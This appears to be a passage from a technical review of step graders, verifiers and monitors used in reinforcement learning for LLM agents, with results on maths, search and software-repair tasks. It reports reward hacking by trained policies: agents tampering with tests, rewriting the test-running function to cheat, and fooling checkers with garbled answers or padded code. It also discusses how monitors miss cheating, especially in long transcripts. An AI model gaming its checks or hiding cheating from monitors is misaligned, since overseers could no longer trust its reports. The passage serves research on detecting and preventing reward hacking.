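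In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to grade the steps of search agents against written principles. At each step, the grader chooses the relevant principles from a fixed list, writes a short analysis, and awards points. The score is the points awarded divided by the points available, so 9 points out of 12 give 0.75.

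A model-based grader can consider what the agent already knew. For example, a query about a king's father is sensible just after the agent identifies the king, but not once it has found the father. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, generated separate criteria for each software repair. For a bug in the web framework Django, one criterion was whether the agent used contradictory test results to rule out possible causes, which no linter or test suite can check.

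But a grader that covers every step can still be inaccurate. On about 2,000 examples with yes-or-no step labels, the grader that Xu and colleagues trained was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the same model before fine-tuning. If it was equally accurate on good and bad steps, its J was about 0.23. The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scored only 11.6%, because it often tried to answer the question instead of grading the step.

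### Three criteria for a verifier

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team names three qualities that a verifier needs. Scalability means that it can produce judgements cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intention the judgements reflect. Robustness means that they stay reliable on unusual inputs and while the policy is learning to exploit them. The team says that most existing verifiers have only two of the three:

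| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they cover little of the intention | Relatively |
| Language-model judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

This classification is useful, but the team did not measure each entry. The team's own repair agents tampered with tests and looked up solutions, so tests are only relatively robust. A judge can also consider everything the user wants and still be wrong, as the 61.3% accuracy shows.

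### Rules and models as checkers of mathematics

The trade-off between faithfulness and robustness is easiest to measure when the correct answer is known. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 model answers to maths problems and had GPT-4o compare each with the answer key. GPT-4o's labels closely matched human judgements on a sample of 1,000.

Rule-based checkers compare answers using hand-written rules. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, because rules miss equivalent forms such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They rejected more correct answers from stronger models and on harder problems. On a set of general science questions, one widely used checker accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

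Huang and colleagues then had a language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. An answer counted as correct if either checker accepted it, so the second stage could only remove false negatives and add false positives. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this combined check. The table shows how accurately two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged the rejected answers, and the policy's best average score on six maths benchmarks during training.

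| Second stage | Share of its acceptances that were right | Share of missed correct answers it recovered | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| Untuned model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| Same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning made the checker more accurate on fixed answers but less useful in training, where the policy learned to exploit it. The ranking of the policies is less certain than the exploitation because each policy's score comes from one run. The evidence of exploitation is a gap between the checker's rewards and GPT-4o's verdicts. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the weaker of their two model-based judges.

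Huang and colleagues found that answers made of empty characters or garbled text easily fooled checkers that wrote out their reasoning, whether or not the checkers had been fine-tuned. Checkers that gave a verdict directly were much more robust, and a training run with one of them showed no reward hacking. So a developer comparing checkers before training should test them on nonsense as well as ordinary answers.

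All of these checkers had the answer key. A model that grades intermediate steps usually has to judge without one.

### Judging a web page by reading it or by using it

A web page can load without errors and still have a broken menu or an unreadable layout, so tests alone are a poor reward for building one. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that checks the code and screenshots against a rubric averaging 26 items per task. The judge ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on the model doing the judging. But it agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons, though ties may account for some of the disagreement. The head-to-head result matters more for training because GRPO compares individual attempts at the same task, while the ranking averages over hundreds of tasks, which hides errors in those comparisons.

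The team also built a judge that operates the page:

1. A model reads the page's structure and the criteria, and writes a full list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model scores the page using frames from the recording, the source code and the criteria.

The team used this interactive judge and two static ones as rewards in separate training runs. With the static judges, the policy raised its reward by writing longer and longer styling and script code. The length stayed stable with the interactive judge, and test scores were higher. The team reports these results as training curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

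The interactive judge also received the source code, so access to code can't fully explain the problem. More likely, the recording gave the judge evidence that extra code could not change. For example, adding more styling won't fix a button that does nothing when clicked. However, the model plans all the actions before the first click, so an unexpected pop-up could disrupt the rest of the plan and make a working page look broken.

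### Trading accuracy for coverage

A small calculation shows why developers accept less accurate graders, and what they risk by doing so. Suppose a trainer credits steps individually, giving 1 to each step that a check approves and 0 to every other step, including those the check can't judge. If useful and useless steps are equally likely to be covered, then

average reward of a useful step − average reward of a useless step = coverage × J

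In an invented example, one check resembles a linter. It judges only 20% of steps, but of those it accepts 95% of the useful ones and 2% of the useless ones, so J = 0.93. The other check is a model that judges every step and accepts 75% of the useful ones and 35% of the useless ones, so J = 0.40.

| Check | Coverage | J | Coverage × J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and accurate | 20% | 0.93 | 0.19 |
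| Broad and inaccurate, before training | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Broad and inaccurate, after the policy exploits it | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At first, the broad check separates useful from useless steps about twice as well as the other check. In the last row, the policy has learned what the grader rewards, and the broad check's false-positive rate has doubled from 35% to 70%. The broad check becomes the worse of the two once that rate passes about 56%, and at 70% it is much worse.

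The calculation assumes that every step matters equally, that the broad check keeps accepting 75% of useful steps, and that the narrow check's error rates don't change. If the narrow check covers the decisive edits, 0.19 understates its value. The product also doesn't reflect whether the errors are random or systematic, which mattered more than the initial J in the arithmetic experiments.

### Letting the final check overrule the grader

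The following remedies all tie step scores to the final result. The simplest is to use the grader only when the final check gives no signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained on maths problems with ordinary GRPO whenever a group contained both right and wrong answers. If every answer was wrong, it switched to the scores of a process reward model. Each step's credit was then the sum of the scores from that step onward, relative to the average of these sums across the group.

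They also tried multiplying the step scores into one reward for the whole answer. With this method, a single mistaken low score can give a good answer a low reward. It would also work badly on long tasks, because 200 steps that each score 0.99 have a product of only 0.13. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K and on average over six benchmarks.

| Learning signal | GSM8K | Average of six |
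|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 71.1 | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores, always | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 71.0 | 26.7 |
| Credit for each step, always | 67.7 | 21.7 |
| Credit for each step, only when all answers are wrong | 72.1 | 27.8 |

Replacing the final check with the product of step scores caused a collapse, and using the grader only on groups where every attempt was wrong prevented it. This restriction mattered more than the method of assigning credit.

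The improvement over ordinary GRPO is less certain. Agrawal and colleagues report average gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but these are averages of relative changes, so small benchmarks with low scores dominate them. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6.

The two models were also compared on a set of hard problems to check whether higher step scores meant better reasoning. The model trained on the product of step scores got 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but only 0.03 from a different one. The model trained with the restricted method got 0.20 and 0.14, so it scored higher on the process reward model that wasn't used in training. But both models answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so it is unclear how much the step scores helped on the problems that need them most.

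The method could also favour long answers. Suppose two wrong answers have four and eight steps, and the grader gives every step 0.5. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 2.0 down to 0.5 for the short answer and 4.0 down to 0.5 for the long one, with an average of 1.92. The first five steps of the long answer get positive credit, but only the first step of the short one does, although the grader rated all the steps equally. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all these sums has no effect. But overrating every step by the same amount does have an effect, because it raises the sums most where many steps remain.

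### Normalizing step and outcome rewards together

Xu and colleagues kept the grader active throughout training but let the final answer decide whether a step's reward was positive or negative. If the step score lies between 0 and 1 and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward for a step = step score + outcome − 1

A step that scores 0.8 earns +0.8 if the final answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong. A step that scores 0.3 earns +0.3 or −0.7. The grader can still rank the steps within a rollout, but no step in a failed rollout earns a positive reward.

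They trained search agents with PPO and compared ways of combining the same two scores. The table shows the exact-match rate for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, averaged over three question sets. The first row shows the average of the published scores on the same sets for Search-R1, an agent trained on outcomes alone.

| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (Search-R1) | 42.9% |
| Raw step scores and outcome | 38.4% |
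| Step scores rescaled to the size of the outcome reward | 43.6% |
| Step scores added to the outcome | 44.6% |
| Step scores and outcome normalized together | 49.1% |

Training with raw step scores produced a worse agent than training without step scores, while joint normalization gave the best result. A grader with only about 61% accuracy can therefore help if the outcome limits how much reward its errors can add. Removing the written principles made the training signal worse, and the average fell to 35.5%.

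These agents ended up making one search per question, and the formula could behave differently on long tasks. If every step scores 0.5, a failed rollout of 10 steps receives −5 and one of 200 steps receives −100, so an agent that is likely to fail scores higher by giving up early. A successful rollout gains 0.5 for each additional step, which rewards padding.

### Learning step rewards from outcomes

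Another approach is to build the connection to the outcome into the grader. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, a paper at the ICLR conference, trained a model to estimate h, the probability that a step is the first to make the right answer unreachable. The probability that the reasoning is still sound after several steps is the product of (1 − h) over those steps, and

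reward for a step = log(1 − h)

If three steps have h = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the estimated chance of a right answer is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405. The rewards are the logs of these three factors, −0.11, −0.69 and −0.11, which add up to log 0.405, so the second step receives most of the penalty.

Under the new formula, no step can earn more than zero, so repetition can't add reward. This helps explain why training went differently with an ordinary process reward model, where the policy collected reward by writing long, repetitive answers while its accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from potential-based shaping, but they keep the final potential and use no other reward. Ng and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the policy is still only as good as the grader's estimate.

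A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9 across six maths benchmarks when trained with an ordinary process reward model, 43.7 with a check of the final answer, 48.5 with the new step rewards, and 49.7 with the new rewards and the final check. The new step rewards' lead over the final check depends heavily on a few problems, shrinking from 4.9 points to 2.3 when the two smallest competition sets are excluded.

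The grader also needed training labels that marked the first wrong step, not only outcomes. When it chose the best of 128 answers, it reached 56.6% accuracy with all of these labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 38.2% with none. Picking the most common answer gave 44.8%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, did without step labels altogether. They train a second copy of the policy to give successful rollouts a higher probability than failed ones. An action's reward is then

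β × log(probability under the second copy / probability under the previous policy)

β is a scaling constant, set to 0.05. If the second copy makes an action twice as likely, the action earns 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035. The trainer normalizes these step rewards separately from the outcome rewards and then adds the two advantages.

Because the second copy keeps learning from new rollouts, an action that stops being associated with success should lose its reward. This makes the grader harder to exploit than a fixed one. But it learns only from the outcome check, so if a weak test suite accepts a trick, the grader will learn to give the trick step rewards too.

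For agents that take several steps, the method raised average success over three seeds from 77.4% with outcome rewards alone to 86.5% on WebShop, and from 86.3% to 91.7% on a visual version of Sokoban. Success also depended on how the signals were combined. In single runs on WebShop, adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, while computing separate advantages and then combining them gave 89.1%.

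The table compares each remedy with training on outcomes alone.

| Remedy | Tasks and model size | Outcome only | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader only when all answers fail (Agrawal and colleagues) | Maths, 1.5B | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| Joint normalization (Xu and colleagues) | Search, seven question sets, 3B | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| Probability of staying correct, plus final check (Zhang and colleagues) | Maths, 7B | 43.7 | 49.7 |
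| Step rewards learned from outcomes (Liu and colleagues) | WebShop, 7B | 77.4 | 86.5 |

The tasks and models differ too much to rank the remedies by their gains, but the remedies suit different situations. The first is the safest with an untrustworthy grader, because it uses the grader only when the final check can't separate the rollouts. The last needs no labelled steps, but it learns from successes, so it helps little on tasks where every rollout fails.

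### Penalizing flagged rollouts or discarding them

A grader can also check for cheating, as the Qwen Team's behaviour monitor does. The trainer then has to decide what to do with flagged rollouts. *Steering RL Training*, a project from the MATS research programme, compared two options on LeetCode programming problems. One subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. The other discarded the rollout so that it had no effect on the update.

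The policy, Qwen3-4B, could cheat by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, it discovered this within about 100 training steps and ended up cheating 79% of the time. The monitors tested were an exact monitor, the same monitor with some verdicts flipped to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%, a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations), and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. Each setting had three runs.

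With the exact monitor, penalizing and discarding rollouts both worked. Cheating stayed near 0% with penalties and at 0.9% with discarding, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With less accurate monitors, penalties prevented cheating better but harmed programming ability more. Across all the monitors, cheating exceeded 20% in four of the runs that discarded rollouts and in one that used penalties, while the models trained with discarding scored about 2 points higher on solving problems.

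A short calculation shows why penalties don't need a perfect monitor. Suppose cheating always passes the tests and honest work passes with probability q. The monitor flags a share a of cheating rollouts and a share b of honest ones, so its own J is a − b. With a penalty P, the average rewards are

cheating: 1 − P × a

honest work: q − P × b

Cheating therefore earns more reward on average whenever q is below 1 − P × J. If the monitor is right 90% of the time on both kinds of rollout, J is 0.8, and with P = 1 cheating earns more only on problems that the policy solves less than 20% of the time. At 70% accuracy, the threshold rises to 60%. A penalty of 1/J removes the incentive to cheat at any success rate, but it also increases the reward lost to each false alarm.

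Discarding flagged rollouts doesn't change the reward for cheating that the monitor misses, so every missed cheat still counts as a full success. If four rollouts in a group cheat and the monitor catches each with 90% probability, it misses at least one in 34% of such groups. False alarms make this worse by removing honest rollouts, which gives the remaining cheats more weight. This happened in one run, where the trainer discarded more than half of all rollouts and cheating took over.

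Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a monitor would prevent cheating. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but none of the three runs with probe-based penalties learned to cheat, compared with one of three with the 90%-accurate monitor. That difference could easily be chance. The judge is stronger evidence, because its accuracy fell to about 50% in training, yet it still caught 85% to 95% of the cheating and penalties based on its verdicts gave some protection. However, it also raised many false alarms, and training with its penalties made the agent clearly worse at programming.

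Monitors' accuracy also fell by about 16 points over the runs where cheating spread. In one of these runs, the policy's answers grew much longer, and the judge was worse at spotting cheating in long answers. If this also happens with agents, a 200-step transcript would give a policy far more room to hide cheating than a single program does.

### Grading unfinished software repairs

Two experiments used graders on repair agents that work through many steps. In one, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a grader to select training data. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, and the grader picked one based on sensible workflow, information gained, planning and avoidance of errors. The researchers kept an attempt only if the final fix passed the tests, then fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 such attempts.

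The model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training, 36.6% after training on attempts selected by tests alone, and 42.6% when the grader had also chosen each action from five candidates. It also needed fewer steps, averaging 32.0 instead of 35.2. If the grader chose a bad action and the repair failed, the tests kept that attempt out of the training data. The tests couldn't remove useless steps from successful attempts, but the grader could help with that. However, the grader saw the reference fix, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would choose actions for a bug that nobody has fixed.

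Yao and colleagues stopped each rollout after 40 steps and had a grader score the unfinished work against criteria written for that task. They trained Qwen3.5-9B using these scores directly as the reward, without running the final tests. The table shows the share of held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over three ways of dividing the benchmark into training and test tasks.

| Training | Tasks solved |
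|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Full rollouts, scored by the final tests | 49.7% |
| First 40 steps of full rollouts, scored by the final tests | 49.8% |
| First 40 steps only, scored by the grader | 51.6% |

The lead of 1.9 points is small, and the published confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. Training with the grader had a clearer effect on token use, which fell by 52.7% even counting the grader's own tokens. That figure doesn't include the work of preparing the criteria.

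The result is surprising because the grader often disagreed with the tests. When two rollouts of the same task had different test results, it ranked the successful one higher only 60.9% of the time. This may be partly because a promising start can still end in failure, which makes the final result itself a noisy measure of the first 40 steps. The grader also gave a usable signal more often. The trainer discarded 34.3% of groups when it used the tests, because all the results in the group were the same, but only 9.9% when it used the grader.

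Yao and colleagues also limited the harm from small grading errors. They dropped groups of rollouts that the grader scored nearly the same, and they didn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation, because doing so would have magnified small differences.

The final tests still shaped the reward indirectly. A stronger model had written the criteria by comparing earlier successful and failed attempts at the same training tasks, and the researchers adjusted the criteria's weights to match the test results. In preliminary experiments, training on criteria that a weaker model wrote without test results did not work as well as training on the tests. It is still unclear whether a grader of unfinished work would be accurate enough for tasks without a reliable final check.
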